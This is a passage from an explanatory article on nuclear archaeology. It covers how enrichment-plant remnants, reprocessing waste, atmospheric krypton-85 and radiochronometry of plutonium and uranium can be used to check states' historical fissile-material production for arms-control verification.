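Their paper also estimated, partly from the running time of machinery, that France produced 14 ± 2 tonnes of HEU, compared with an earlier estimate of 35 ± 5 tonnes. Published flow rates implied an output of about 580 kilograms a year. A French newspaper reported that by June 1995 some of the original compressors had run for more than 200,000 hours, which comes to about 23 years of operation with the plant's last year added. Running hours are useful evidence of separative work, but they have to be recorded before the compressors are scrapped.

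In 2024, Göttsche's *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* still described methods for enrichment as existing only "to a limited extent".

### What is left of the plants

All the world's gaseous diffusion plants had closed by June 2013, and several have since been demolished or are being demolished. The HEU figures below are those Philippe and Glaser list, plus their own lower estimate for Pierrelatte.

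| Plant | HEU produced | Years of HEU production | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, diffusion plant | 491 tonnes | 1945–64 | Last process building came down in 2016 |
| Portsmouth | 552 tonnes | 1956–92 | One of three process buildings gone, demolition of the second under way |
| Paducah | None (low-enriched uranium only) | – | Enrichment ended in May 2013 |
| Capenhurst, England | about 11 tonnes | 1954–62 | Dismantled, with 99 percent of the material recycled |
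| Pierrelatte, France | about 14 or 35 tonnes | 1967–96 | Equipment dismantled, barriers ground up |

At Portsmouth, workers removed more than 7,000 components and shipped them away for disposal, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Portsmouth D&D Program*. They began demolishing the X-326 building in 2021 and had reduced it to its floor slab by 2022, the trade publication ExchangeMonitor reported. Demolition of the second building, X-333, started in November 2025 and should finish in 2030, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Demolition of X-333 gets underway at Portsmouth* (2025). By June 2026 crews had removed the last of its nearly 15,000 asbestos panels, according to the Department of Energy's *Portsmouth Crews Remove 15,000 Panels From Facility, Advancing Demolition* (2026). X-333 once held the site's largest enrichment equipment. The largest stages in a diffusion plant handle low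 enrichments, so parts from X-333 would provide little evidence about HEU.

Oak Ridge is also demolishing the buildings of its wartime electromagnetic plant. Nuclear News' *Oak Ridge completes demolition of Alpha-2 enrichment facility* (2026) reports that one came down in January 2026. Crews had prepared another for demolition to start that summer, according to Nuclear News' *Oak Ridge hails demolition of two enrichment buildings in single year* (2026). The electromagnetic plant made only 1.4 tonnes of HEU, so the loss of its buildings matters much less for the national total.

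Capenhurst contained 160,000 tonnes of metal and concrete. Contractors sold nearly all of it as clean scrap, and Philippe and Glaser could not establish whether the small remainder, which went to a radioactive waste store, included any barriers. At Pierrelatte, workers spent a year and a half flushing out uranium after the plant closed in 1996. They then ground up the barriers, mixed them together and sealed them in concrete. About 5 million older tubes, replaced in 1967 and 1968, are buried on the site, but they come from the low-enrichment end of the plant and could provide evidence only about its first two and a half years. After cleaning, some compressors each still contained about 900 grams of uranium compounds, which might be enough to analyse.

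The Soviet Union replaced much of its equipment while it was still making HEU. According to Podvig, it dismantled three diffusion plants at Novouralsk in the Urals in 1966 and 1967 and began taking apart the last one in 1973. It also replaced early centrifuges with newer models. Even a reliable method for analyzing corrosion layers or gaskets would therefore reveal little about the early decades unless someone kept old parts.

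At least a few parts from production plants have reached a laboratory, where Wood and colleagues used them in corrosion research. Sharp recommended measuring tails before anyone re-enriches them and keeping wastes from different periods separate. Philippe and Glaser urged governments to keep some contaminated barriers intact, or at least to analyse them before disposal. A single tube out of several million might contain enough uranium to distinguish one production history from another, so a useful collection of tubes from each part of a plant could fit in a small storeroom.

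## Reprocessing waste and its decaying isotopes

Waste from a reprocessing plant can sometimes show that workers dissolved undeclared fuel, whereas graphite from declared reactors cannot reveal a hidden reactor. Extracting the uranium and plutonium from dissolved fuel leaves a highly radioactive liquid. This liquid contains traces of plutonium and nearly all the fission products, the lighter atoms that form when heavy nuclei split.

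High-level reprocessing waste is too dangerous to discard and has almost no use, so states usually keep it in guarded tanks or stores for decades. It may still be accessible after the reactor and the reprocessing plant are gone. *Examining Reprocessing Waste to Help Estimate Past Plutonium Production*, a 2017 conference paper, proposed using the waste as independent evidence where inspectors cannot sample a reactor core, and to check the core samples where they can.

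### What the waste records, and what fades

The mix of isotopes in the waste depends on the fuel's burnup, the type of reactor, and how long ago the fuel left it. Burnup matters because some isotopes form in two steps. Fission produces stable caesium-133, for example, and some of it then absorbs a neutron and becomes caesium-134. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more caesium-134 it contains relative to caesium-137, which comes almost entirely from fission. The type of reactor matters because neutron energies differ between types, and they affect how often each isotope absorbs a neutron.

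Once the fuel leaves the reactor, the radioactive isotopes only decay:

| Isotope | Half-life | Left after 40 years | What its loss makes hard to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium-134 | 2.07 years | 1.5 in a million | The discharge date to within a few months |
| Europium-154 | 8.6 years | 4% | The ages of older batches in a mixed tank |
| Krypton-85 | 10.8 years | 8% | How much fuel a country dissolved in a given period |
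| Caesium-137 | 30.1 years | 40% | The total amount of fission behind the waste, but only after centuries |

Krypton-85 is a gas and mostly escapes when the fuel dissolves, so analysts have to look for it in the air.

Evidence of burnup lasts much longer than evidence of when the fuel was irradiated. Caesium-134 decays into stable barium-134, and europium-154 into stable gadolinium-154. An analyst who measures these products a century later can still learn how heavily the reactor irradiated the fuel, but has fewer ways to date the irradiation.

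Waste is harder to date when batches are mixed. If a tank holds waste from two equal batches of fuel with the same burnup, one 5 years old and the other 40, the newer batch still has 67 percent of its europium-154 and the older one has 4 percent. The older batch therefore supplies only about 6 percent of the europium-154 in the tank. Studies of this kind typically assume measurement errors of 5 or 10 percent, which would be enough to hide the older batch's contribution.

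### North Korea in 1992

North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had reprocessed fuel only once, in 1990, when it dissolved damaged rods containing 84 grams of plutonium. It showed the separated plutonium to inspectors, who found that 2.4 percent of it was plutonium-240, a heavier isotope that accumulates with burnup. The traces of plutonium in the waste were only about 2.25 percent plutonium-240.

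Chemical separation does not change the isotope mix, so the product and the waste from one batch should match. North Korea's did not, which meant that other fuel had also gone through the plant. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* recounts the International Atomic Energy Agency's conclusion that North Korea had separated kilogram quantities of undeclared plutonium. The plutonium could have come from more of the Yongbyon reactor's fuel, from a Soviet-supplied research reactor nearby, or from both. The agency could not fully reconstruct what had happened.

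A simplified calculation shows why the plutonium-240 alone could not settle the amount. Assume that the waste was well mixed and that each batch lost the same share of its plutonium to it. If a fraction x percent of the undeclared plutonium was plutonium-240, the undeclared amount was:

84 g × (2.4 − 2.25) / (2.25 − x)

| Plutonium-240 in the undeclared material | Undeclared plutonium |
|---|---|
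| 2.0% | 50 grams |
| 2.2% | 250 grams |
| 2.24% | 1.3 kilograms |
| 2.249% | 12.6 kilograms |

The inspectors had no sample of the undeclared plutonium, so they did not know x. A tiny change in x could be the difference between a laboratory quantity and enough plutonium for three weapons.

### Working backwards from the waste

With more isotopes, analysts can solve for more unknowns. A computer model can predict the waste that a given reactor history would produce, but no formula runs the calculation in reverse. Göttsche and colleagues therefore use Bayesian inference, which tests many possible histories and gives each a probability:

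p(history | measurements) ∝ p(measurements | history) × p(history)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term, the prior, is how likely each history seemed before anyone measured the waste. The middle term is how well that history predicts the measurements. Their product gives the posterior, the updated probability. Full reactor simulations are too slow to repeat tens of thousands of times, so the researchers run a few hundred or more and train a fast statistical model to estimate the results of the rest.

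Göttsche illustrated the method with an invented state that declared one civilian campaign and hid a military one. The declared campaign took place 10 years before the measurement, with a burnup of 1.8 megawatt-days per kilogram, and made plutonium that was 92 percent plutonium-239. The hidden campaign took place 30 years before the measurement, with a burnup of 0.8, and made weapon-grade plutonium that was 96 percent plutonium-239. The waste from both went into one tank, and 40 percent of it came from the declared campaign. The reactor was a model of one at Savannah River.

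The analysis had five unknowns: two burnups, two ages and the mixing ratio. Göttsche simulated measurements of five isotopes (caesium-137, europium-154, molybdenum-95, neodymium-142 and strontium-90), each with a 5 percent uncertainty. In one run, the prior allowed any burnup from 0 to 3 and any age from 0 to 50 years. In another, the prior was based on the declaration and limited the declared campaign to burnups of 1.7 to 1.9 and ages of 9 to 11 years.

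Both runs recovered all five values. Accepting the declared campaign reduced the uncertainty about the hidden one by roughly 30 to 50 percent, because it left less of the mixture to explain. A true record of one campaign can therefore help inspectors find another that the state left out. But if the declared figures were false, the narrow prior based on them would exclude the right answer, so inspectors would also want to run the analysis without it.

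The mixing ratio also helps convert burnup into a quantity of plutonium. If records showed that the declared campaign used 20 tonnes of fuel, the hidden one must have used 30. At 800 megawatt-days per tonne and about one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, that fuel would have yielded roughly 24 kilograms, enough for six weapons.

### How well it works on simulated waste

In *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste*, Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche (2024) tested the method on many more simulated samples. The first 600 were of unmixed waste, 200 from each of three reactor types: a graphite reactor modelled on Yongbyon, a pressurised light-water reactor and a pressurised heavy-water reactor. The method had to identify the reactor type and estimate the fuel's burnup, age and original enrichment, and the reactor's power density. It recovered all five for 573 samples. It misidentified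 the reactor type for one sample and could not determine it for another.

That result is easier to achieve than it sounds. A value counted as recovered if it fell within the range that the method considered 95 percent probable, and any well-calibrated method should manage that about 95 percent of the time, however wide its ranges. The ranges were nearly always much narrower than the ones the analysis started with, which is better evidence for the method. However, none of the samples was more than about 27 years old, and much Cold War waste is twice that age.

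The researchers then mixed waste from two batches of light-water reactor fuel. The method usually succeeded if at least one batch had a high burnup but mostly failed if both had a low burnup. This is a serious limitation, since states make weapon-grade plutonium at low burnup. The method could still show that the burnup was low, with a 99 percent probability that it was below 15 megawatt-days per kilogram, which would be enough to cast doubt on a claim that all the waste came from ordinary power-station fuel.

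Göttsche's hypothetical state also had two low-burnup batches, and the method succeeded with them. But that analysis started with a burnup range of 0 to 3 instead of 0.5 to 50, and assumed measurement errors of 5 percent instead of 10. Inspectors' prior knowledge of a reactor may matter as much as the sample.

In *Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis*, Jung, Bosse and Göttsche (2025) applied the approach, which they call the Bayesian Reprocessing Waste Analysis Method (BRAM), to a low-burnup programme with a more complicated history. The Yongbyon reactor discharged at least five cores of fuel between 1986 and 2018, and may have discharged another during a shutdown of 70 to 100 days in 1989. At the estimated burnup of 185 megawatt-days per tonne, a full 50-tonne core discharged that year would have contained about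 8 kilograms of plutonium, enough for two weapons.

The researchers simulated a tank with waste from five cores and analysed eight isotope ratios, starting from different assumptions:

- When they started with the best public estimates of burnup, the analysis added little. The results were consistent with those estimates but mostly no more precise.
- When they allowed a much wider range of burnups, the results peaked at the correct value for all five cores.
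- When they deliberately set all the burnups too high, the results piled up at the lower limit, a sign that the assumptions were wrong and that the true values were lower.

The method could not recover the age of any core, but it did distinguish five discharges from six. Jung and colleagues fitted both histories to simulated waste from each, and the correct history scored higher both times. If this worked on real waste, it could help answer the question inspectors have had since 1992. However, they assumed that North Korea discharged either the whole core in 1989 or none of it, and a partial discharge would probably be harder to detect.

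### From simulations to real samples

All these results come from simulations. In the 2024 study, researchers used the same fast model to generate the samples and to interpret them, so any mistake in its physics would have affected both steps equally and gone unnoticed. They included a general allowance for error but did not work out how accurately a laboratory could measure each isotope.

Tests on real material have begun. In 2021, Figueroa and Goettsche reported first trials with measurements of spent fuel and of reprocessing liquid from the European Commission's research centre in Karlsruhe, in *Nuclear Archaeology Based On Measurements Of Reprocessing Waste*. In an abstract for a 2026 German physics conference, published in DPG's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2026), Jung used a public database of measured spent-fuel compositions to correctly reconstruct the operating parameters of one Magnox-type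 graphite reactor and one pressurised water reactor. Jung calls these the first steps towards validation.

*Reconstructing reactor operating histories using INDEPTH code*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reports that an older American program matched operators' burnup figures for real fuel to within 7 percent when analysts measured the fuel from outside, and to within 2 percent when they dissolved a sample. But spent fuel is an easier test than a waste tank, because each piece has a single history. A blind test like the one on graphite at Trawsfynydd, but using mixed waste from a reactor with good records, would be much more convincing.

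### Tanks, glass and burial

Inspectors need a representative sample of the waste to use any of these methods. Operators often put waste from many batches in one tank, and Jung and Göttsche (2024), in *Inferring Reactor Parameters from Nuclear Waste with Bayesian Inference*, expect that some tanks also contain waste from several reactors. Each batch adds at least three unknowns: its burnup, its age and its share of the mixture. Five or six batches may be manageable if the reactor is well known. The American and Russian programmes processed so many batches that analysts would have to group them and estimate only averages.

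The contents of a tank also separate. Some elements stay dissolved while others sink into the sludge, so a sample from the top may contain too much caesium and too little of the elements that sank. Analysts reduce this problem by comparing isotopes of the same element, which behave almost identically, but this does not help if the layers came from different batches. In 2000 the US National Academy of Sciences judged that thorough sampling of American tanks was not practical, because some residue was hard to reach or stuck to corroded steel. European countries keep their waste in a different chemical form that is easier to measure.

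Many states eventually turn the liquid into glass, a process called vitrification. The European Nuclear Society's *Vitrification* describes the French method, in which operators heat the liquid until it evaporates and then melt the remaining granules with glass at 1,100°C. The heat does not alter the isotopes, though analysts would have to check that the added glass contained none of the elements they wanted to measure. But the process destroys any layers in the liquid from different periods, and inspectors who want a sample afterward must cut into a sealed, intensely radioactive canister behind heavy shielding. Taking small samples before each batch enters the melter would be much easier.

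Burial in a deep repository restricts access further. Neutrino detectors might eventually help, because decaying fission products emit neutrinos that pass through rock and steel. Bernstein, Bowden and colleagues (2020, *Colloquium*) think detecting waste this way could be possible in some cases with more research. The signal weakens as the waste ages and would give little information about individual batches.

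### Plutonium counted as lost

Waste also matters as the loss term in the material balance, and the American figures show how uncertain that term can be. The 12.7-tonne estimate mentioned earlier is not the government's, although people sometimes present it as an official revision. It comes from Robert Alvarez, a former Department of Energy official, and the department's own figures are lower:

| Estimate of plutonium in waste, in tonnes | To 1994 | To 2009 |
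|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy, amount written off the books | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| Department of Energy, amount thought to be in the waste | 3.9 | 9.7 |
| Alvarez, amount discarded at weapons sites | – | 12.7 |

Alvarez's total, published in the Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2011), includes 2.7 tonnes in high-level waste and 7.9 tonnes in solid waste awaiting or undergoing disposal. Alvarez attributes the increase partly to better measurements and partly to the disposal of residues once meant for weapons.

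Most of the 5.8 tonnes that the Department of Energy added to its estimate of plutonium in waste came from reclassification. New discards accounted for 4.4 tonnes, mainly residues that Rocky Flats and other sites had been keeping to recover the plutonium. When the sites decided not to recover it, material that had counted as stock became waste. This did not change the estimate of how much plutonium the country had ever produced.

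Most of the other 1.4 tonnes came from correcting old errors. Better sampling and modelling of Hanford's waste tanks added 380 kilograms, and recalculating Rocky Flats' early shipments to Idaho added 769. When the department enters the Rocky Flats correction in the national balance, the inventory difference should fall from 2.4 tonnes to about 1.6. Measurements made decades later can improve an account that was wrong from the start, provided the waste is still accessible.

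Later estimates do not always agree, however. Alvarez put the plutonium in Hanford's waste at about 4 tonnes, while the department's figure for 2009 was 2.1 tonnes. The two figures may not cover exactly the same material, but the difference is enough plutonium for more than 450 weapons. One Hanford waste crib, a structure for draining liquid into the soil, may have contained 150 kilograms of plutonium instead of the 27 kilograms once assumed.

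This uncertainty would help a state hide material by exaggerating its losses. If it had lost 9.7 tonnes but declared 12.7, it could keep 3 tonnes, enough for 750 weapons. Inspectors would have to measure the waste to detect this, and the Department of Energy warns that even its own waste figures are highly uncertain. Test sites present a similar problem. Around 2012, a survey team at the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan found plutonium residue in five new areas, some of which contained enough for a weapon.

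Plutonium in waste may also still be usable. The residues at Rocky Flats were worth keeping until the policy changed, and a state could reverse such a change. Inspectors would need to know how much plutonium the waste contained and how hard it would be to recover.

### Krypton-85 and Soviet plutonium

During the Cold War the United States could not sample Soviet waste directly, but it could test the air for krypton-85. This gas stays trapped in reactor fuel until workers cut the fuel open or dissolve it. Krypton hardly reacts with anything, so at most plants it went up the chimney and spread around the world. Lightly irradiated fuel contains roughly a milligram of krypton-85 for each gram of plutonium.

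Analysts estimated the total amount of krypton-85 in the atmosphere by multiplying its measured concentration in the air by the size of the atmosphere. They allowed for decay, subtracted known releases from Western reprocessing plants and other sources, and attributed most of the rest to the Soviet Union. From the Soviet share, they estimated how much energy the reprocessed fuel had released, and therefore roughly how much plutonium it had contained. The plutonium estimate was closer to an upper limit than an exact figure, because reactors making tritium also produced krypton-85.

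The method worked best when Soviet releases made up a large part of the total. In a hypothetical example, the atmosphere contains 100 units of krypton-85, measured to within 3 percent, and known releases account for 70, estimated to within 5 percent. That leaves 30 ± 4.6 units as the estimate of Soviet releases. If civilian reprocessing then grows until the atmosphere contains 400 units and known releases account for 370, the same percentage errors give an estimate of 30 ± 22. Large commercial plants in France and Britain caused this kind of growth.

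Nobody could repeat the Cold War measurements now. Only about 1.4 percent of the krypton-85 released in 1960 was left by 2026, and it had mixed with gas from every later year and every other plant. Analysts can't distinguish it from the rest, so to find the concentration in 1960 they need a measurement made at the time or a sealed air sample with a reliable date.

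## What dating plutonium and uranium can and cannot show

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium slowly decay into other elements, which stay in the material until someone purifies it. In radiochronometry, analysts measure how much of these elements has built up to calculate when the material was last purified. The technique does not depend on archives or former staff, and a tenth of a gram of metal can be enough. Waste becomes harder to date as its short-lived isotopes decay, but most of the decay products in plutonium and uranium become easier to measure over time. The main threat to this evidence is handling, because one round of chemical purification can erase the evidence of another done fifty years earlier.

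### The age equation

A radioactive isotope, the parent, decays into another, the daughter. Each has a decay constant, λ, which is 0.693 divided by its half-life and gives the rate at which its atoms decay. Let P be the number of parent atoms and D the number of daughter atoms, with decay constants λ₁ and λ₂. D rises as parents decay and falls as daughters decay in turn:

dD/dt = λ₁P − λ₂D

The number of parents falls as P = P₀ × e^(−λ₁t), where P₀ is the number at purification and t is the time since then. If purification removed every daughter atom, D was zero at the start, and the solution is:

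D = P₀ × λ₁ / (λ₂ − λ₁) × (e^(−λ₁t) − e^(−λ₂t))

Nobody knows P₀, but dividing D by P cancels it out. The ratio R = D/P, which a laboratory can measure, is:

R = λ₁ / (λ₂ − λ₁) × (1 − e^((λ₁ − λ₂)t))

Solving for t gives the age:

t = ln(1 + R × (λ₁ − λ₂) / λ₁) / (λ₁ − λ₂)

When t is short compared with both half-lives, this is very nearly R / λ₁.

*Guidance on Radiochronometry* (Williams, Gaffney and Kristo, 2016) calls the result a "model age" because it depends on a simplified model of the sample's history. The model assumes that purification removed all of the daughter and that no parent or daughter atoms have entered or left the sample since, except through decay. For the model age to be correct, these assumptions must hold and the measurement must be accurate. Subtracting the model age from the date of analysis gives a model date.

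The half-lives in this table come from the same guidance, and the last column follows from the equation.

| Parent (half-life) | Daughter (half-life) | Daughter atoms per 10,000 parent atoms after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-234 (245,620 years) | Thorium-230 (75,584 years) | 1.4 |
| Uranium-235 (704 million years) | Protactinium-231 (32,670 years) | 0.0005 |
| Plutonium-241 (14.3 years) | Americium-241 (433 years) | 97,000 |
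| Plutonium-240 (6,561 years) | Uranium-236 (23 million years) | 53 |
| Plutonium-239 (24,100 years) | Uranium-235 (704 million years) | 14 |

Uranium-235 first decays into thorium-231, but half of that is gone in about a day, so analysts treat protactinium-231 as the daughter.

Laboratories usually measure these ratios with a mass spectrometer, which counts atoms directly. Williams, Hutcheon and colleagues, in *Radiochronometry by Mass Spectrometry*, assume that a modern instrument detects about 1 percent of the atoms in a sample. The older method was to count the radiation from atoms as they decayed, but only about one thorium-230 atom in six million decays in a week.

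### Thorium in uranium

For uranium-234, λ₁ is 0.693 / 245,620, or about 2.82 × 10^−6 per year. After 50 years the ratio of thorium-230 to uranium-234 is therefore about:

50 × 2.82 × 10^−6 ≈ 1.4 × 10^−4

That is 1.4 thorium atoms for every 10,000 of uranium-234. Now suppose that purification left one thorium atom for every 100,000 of uranium-234. The leftover thorium looks exactly like thorium from decay, and it adds:

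10^−5 / (2.82 × 10^−6) ≈ 3.5 years

This leftover thorium-230 adds about 3.5 years to the uranium's apparent age, whatever its true age, because thorium-230 hardly decays over a human lifetime. Uranium purified 5 years ago would seem to be 8.5 years old, an error of 70 percent, while uranium purified 50 years ago would seem to be 53.5 years old, an error of 7 percent. Imperfect purification therefore causes a smaller percentage error in dating Cold War material than in dating recent material.

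Purification has to be very thorough to make the error from leftover thorium negligible. The guidance gives the example of a 20-year-old sample whose age a laboratory can measure to within about a month. To keep the error smaller than that, purification must leave fewer than one atom of thorium-230 for every 4 million or so atoms of uranium-234.

Many materials are much less pure than this. *A beginner's guide to uranium chronometry in nuclear forensics and safeguards* (Stanley, 2012) cites a Canadian ore concentrate that was 38 years old but had a model age of about 3,370 years because the mill had left so much thorium in it. Even carefully made laboratory standards had this problem. In another study that Stanley reviewed, six of seven uranium standards seemed older than they were.

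### Americium in plutonium

About 9 percent of the plutonium-241 remains after 50 years and 2 percent after 80. Its decay product, americium-241, lasts much longer, so the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 rises from about 10 at 50 years to 43 at 80. This steep rise helps keep the date precise, because a 1 percent error in the ratio shifts the date by only ten or eleven weeks at either age.

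Measuring the ratio that well gets harder, however, as the plutonium-241 decays. Fresh weapon-grade plutonium has about one atom of plutonium-241 for every 200 of plutonium-239. After 80 years it has about one for every 10,000, and contamination can distort the date more. If 80-year-old plutonium were contaminated with 1 percent fresh plutonium of the same grade, the americium date would be about 8 years too recent. The date from plutonium-240 would change by less than a year.

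Plutonium-240 loses only about half a percent of its atoms in 50 years, so its daughter, uranium-236, builds up at an almost steady rate. Plutonium-240 and plutonium-239 should therefore become more dependable clocks than americium for the oldest plutonium, but americium still works well on metal from around 1960. *A case study in plutonium radiochronometry using multiple isotope systems* (Gaffney, Wimpenny and colleagues, 2018) reports that the americium clock dated a 56-year-old sample to within 174 days, compared with 223 days for the plutonium-239 clock.

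### How accurate the dates are

The best test of a dating method is to date material whose purification date is known. Williams, Wimpenny and Parsons-Davis (2023), in *New NBL Pu Isotopic Standards C137A and C136A as Working Reference Materials*, describe two batches of American plutonium standards that were 51 and 52 years old when a laboratory purified them again. Purification of the first batch ended at 8 p.m. on September 28, 2021. Analysts separated the newly formed americium about six weeks after the first batch was purified and five weeks after the second. The purification dates calculated from americium matched the actual times to within their uncertainty of about four hours. Most of the dates calculated from uranium were two or three days too early because the process had left a small fraction of the old uranium in the plutonium.

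The errors would be larger for old material. Four hours is about 0.4 percent of six weeks, and 0.4 percent of 50 years is more than ten weeks.

In *Intercomparison of the Radio-Chronometric Ages of Plutonium-Certified Reference Materials*, Mathew, Kayzar-Boggs and colleagues (2019) compared the dates that four independent laboratories obtained for four plutonium standards, which differed in chemical form, isotopic composition and period of production. Laboratories that specialised in trace amounts had only slightly larger uncertainties than those that handled bulk samples. This is useful for inspectors, who might be allowed only a tiny sample. The study also established consensus dates that other laboratories can use to check their work. However, laboratories can agree on a ratio and still get the date wrong if the original purification was incomplete.

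*Application of plutonium radiochronometry to the analysis of plutonium age dating* (2022), from the European Union's Joint Research Centre, reports a blind test in which analysts dated a test material using current techniques. The test was meant to build confidence in using those techniques to certify a plutonium dating standard. Dating standards already existed for uranium but not for plutonium.

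*Developing Radium-226 and Actinium-227 Age-Dating Techniques* (Kayzar and Williams, 2015) reports tests of four dating methods on a uranium standard purified on January 8, 1959. Two of the methods used radium-226 and actinium-227, which form further down the decay chains. The four methods gave dates from April 1958 to July 1960, so the largest error was only about 18 months after more than 50 years.

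Uncertainty in the half-lives adds little to these errors. Stanley complained in 2012 that the half-life of uranium-234 was uncertain by 600 years, about twice the target uncertainty for evidence in court. By 2016 *Guidance on Radiochronometry* could use a newer value, uncertain by 260 years. That is about 0.1 percent of the half-life, which corresponds to an error of less than three weeks in a 50-year age.

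Recent work has focused on better standards and smaller samples. Edwards, Varga and colleagues (2024) revised the protactinium ages of uranium standards in *Updated uranium reference material 231Pa/235U consensus model ages for nuclear forensics*. *Utilization of traceable standards to validate plutonium isotopic purification* (2025) used four plutonium standards to test ways of separating plutonium from its decay products.

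*Uranium Particle Age Dating, Aggregation, and Model Age Best Estimators* (Groopman, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) covers the statistics of dating single uranium particles, which inspectors might find in dust from an enrichment plant. After 50 years, a particle of HEU oxide one micrometre across would contain only about 13,000 atoms of thorium-230. If the instrument detected 1 percent of them, random variation alone would make the age uncertain by more than four years. Younger particles contain even less thorium, and the range of likely ages becomes lopsided, so reporting an age with equal margins on each side can mislead.

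### When the clocks disagree

A sample usually contains several parent-daughter pairs, and comparing them is the main way to test the assumptions behind a model age. If a process removed all the daughters at once, every pair should give the same date. The dates would rarely match if some daughters were left behind, because each element behaves differently in chemical processing.

Gaffney and colleagues dated two pieces of American plutonium metal from storage. For one piece, the five main clocks gave dates between January 1959 and March 1960, close to its known origin in the early 1960s. Acid-based methods in common use at the time would have removed uranium, americium and neptunium from the plutonium together, starting these clocks at the same time. A sixth clock, based on plutonium-242 and uranium-238, gave an age of more than 170,000 years. The metal contained about 70 parts per million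 of ordinary uranium by weight, probably picked up during manufacture, which distorted the result of the only clock that relied on uranium-238.

The clocks can also give different dates for material that has only been melted. One sample of HEU metal was cast from older scrap at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee on January 14, 2004. Kayzar and Williams measured four of the dates below, and Gates added the fifth in *Helium Age-Dating of Fuel-Cycle Materials for Nuclear Forensics*. Helium builds up in uranium because uranium emits alpha particles, which are helium nuclei.

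| Decay product | Model date | Difference from the casting date |
|---|---|---|
| Thorium-230 | May 2004 | 4 months too recent |
| Helium | January 2003 | 1 year too early |
| Radium-226 | April 2002 | 21 months too early |
| Actinium-227 | October 1986 | 17 years too early |
| Protactinium-231 | April 1975 | 29 years too early |

Casting removed thorium from the molten metal but left a lot of protactinium, which made the protactinium date too early. The actinium date was also too early because actinium forms from protactinium. The helium age was 8 percent too old, which Gates attributed to the melt retaining about 2.5 percent of the helium already in the scrap. The stored metal loses very little helium, since even ten years at 400°C would release only about 1 percent.

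The thorium date is more troubling than the older ones, because leftover decay products cannot make a sample look too young. Some thorium may have been lost when workers cut the metal, or may have stuck to the vials that held the dissolved samples for five years. A measurement error could also explain the date. Inspectors should therefore be wary of calling a declaration false over a difference of a few months.

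When two dating methods give different dates for a sample, they can reveal more of its history than when they agree. An inspector with only the thorium date would know that someone had processed this uranium around 2004, but the protactinium date suggests that the uranium already existed in the 1970s.

### Plutonium made in 1960 and purified in 1985

A model date is the date of the last purification, not of production. Plutonium's clocks start when a reprocessing plant separates it, which may be years after it formed in the reactor, and later purification can reset them.

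Suppose that a state made and separated a batch of plutonium in 1960 and purified it again in 1985. The dates that inspectors would find today depend on what the second process removed:

| What workers removed in 1985 | Americium-241 date | Uranium-236 date |
|---|---|---|
| Americium and all the uranium | 1985 | 1985 |
| Americium only | 1985 | 1960 |
| Americium and 90 percent of the uranium | 1985 | about 1982 |

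If workers removed all the americium and uranium, the 1960 date can no longer be recovered. If they removed only the americium, both dates can be. If they left a tenth of the uranium, it would add two and a half years to the uranium age, giving a date in a year when nothing happened to the material.

Americium emits gamma rays that add to workers' radiation exposure, so they often had an innocent reason to remove only the americium. They could extract it by bringing molten plutonium into contact with molten salt. *Pyrochemical Processing of Plutonium* (Coops, Knighton and Mullins, 1982) describes this method as already in routine use. Finding many americium dates from the 1980s in a stock would therefore not be suspicious in itself.

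The second plutonium sample studied by Gaffney and colleagues had a history of this kind. According to records, workers cast it on August 24, 1982. The americium date was July 1981, but the three uranium dates fell between November 1974 and June 1975. The researchers concluded that workers had removed the americium with molten salt shortly before casting, and that an earlier process had removed the uranium in about 1975. Workers at the time commonly combined batches with different histories when casting, so the dates are averages, and 1975 may not be the year in which any of the batches was purified.

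Thorough purification can also leave traces of decay products. In the 2023 work on plutonium standards, one batch still contained about 12 nanograms of neptunium-237 per milligram of plutonium after purification. Neptunium-237 forms when americium-241 decays. By the standard decay equations, dating this batch by its neptunium would have given an age of about seven years on the day it was purified. The other batch contained far less, so inspectors could not count on finding such a trace.

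The share of plutonium-241 provides another clue because it keeps falling after the fuel leaves the reactor. Purifying the metal does not affect this decline, since chemical separation does not change the isotope mix. By 2026, plutonium made in 1960 has about 4 percent of its original plutonium-241, while plutonium made in 1985 has about 14 percent. If both started with the same share, inspectors could easily tell them apart even if every clock dated both to 1985.

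The two samples in the 2018 study allow a rough check of this idea. They contained nearly the same proportion of plutonium-240, so they probably came from fuel of similar burnup, but the newer sample had 2.2 times as much plutonium-241. With a half-life of 14.3 years, that ratio corresponds to 16 years of decay, close to the gap between 1959–60 and 1975. However, the newer sample also contained more plutonium-242, which suggests its original share of plutonium-241 may have been higher, so the match may be partly luck. To date production this way, analysts need the original share, which depends on the reactor and how it ran. They would have to take it from the state's records or a computer model.

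### Blended material

If workers melt together equal amounts of plutonium purified in 1960 and 1980, and both have the same original composition, the uranium-236 clock gives the average date, 1970. The americium clock, read in 2026, gives about 1972 because the newer plutonium has more plutonium-241 left and so has a greater effect on the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241.

The gap of more than two years is large enough to measure, but inspectors would struggle to interpret it. A single batch purified in 1972 by a process that left a little uranium behind would produce the same pair of dates. Records of the casting or samples of the original batches might settle the question. Without either, inspectors could rule out a single complete purification but could not determine which other history was true.

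Blending also makes dating more items less useful. If a plant routinely mixed old and new metal, a hundred items might all have dates near 1975 even though the plutonium came from thirty years of production. Inspectors could not use those dates to estimate how much the state made each year.

### Quantities and hidden items

A model date is calculated from a ratio, so it cannot show how much material was produced. Gaffney and colleagues dissolved 117 milligrams of the older metal, and their dates would have been the same whether that sample came from a single 4-kilogram piece or from one of a thousand identical pieces.

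Hidden items do not affect the dates of the items inspectors see. Dating can therefore help show whether a declaration is correct, but it cannot show that the declaration is complete.

Inspectors could compare the spread of dates in a state's plutonium with its declared history. If the state said it had separated a third of its plutonium in the 1960s but almost none of the items had dates from that decade, inspectors could ask where the older metal was. The state might truthfully reply that it had used that metal in tests or purified it again. To check that answer, inspectors would need records of the later processing, or the waste from it.

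### Checking an item against its declared history

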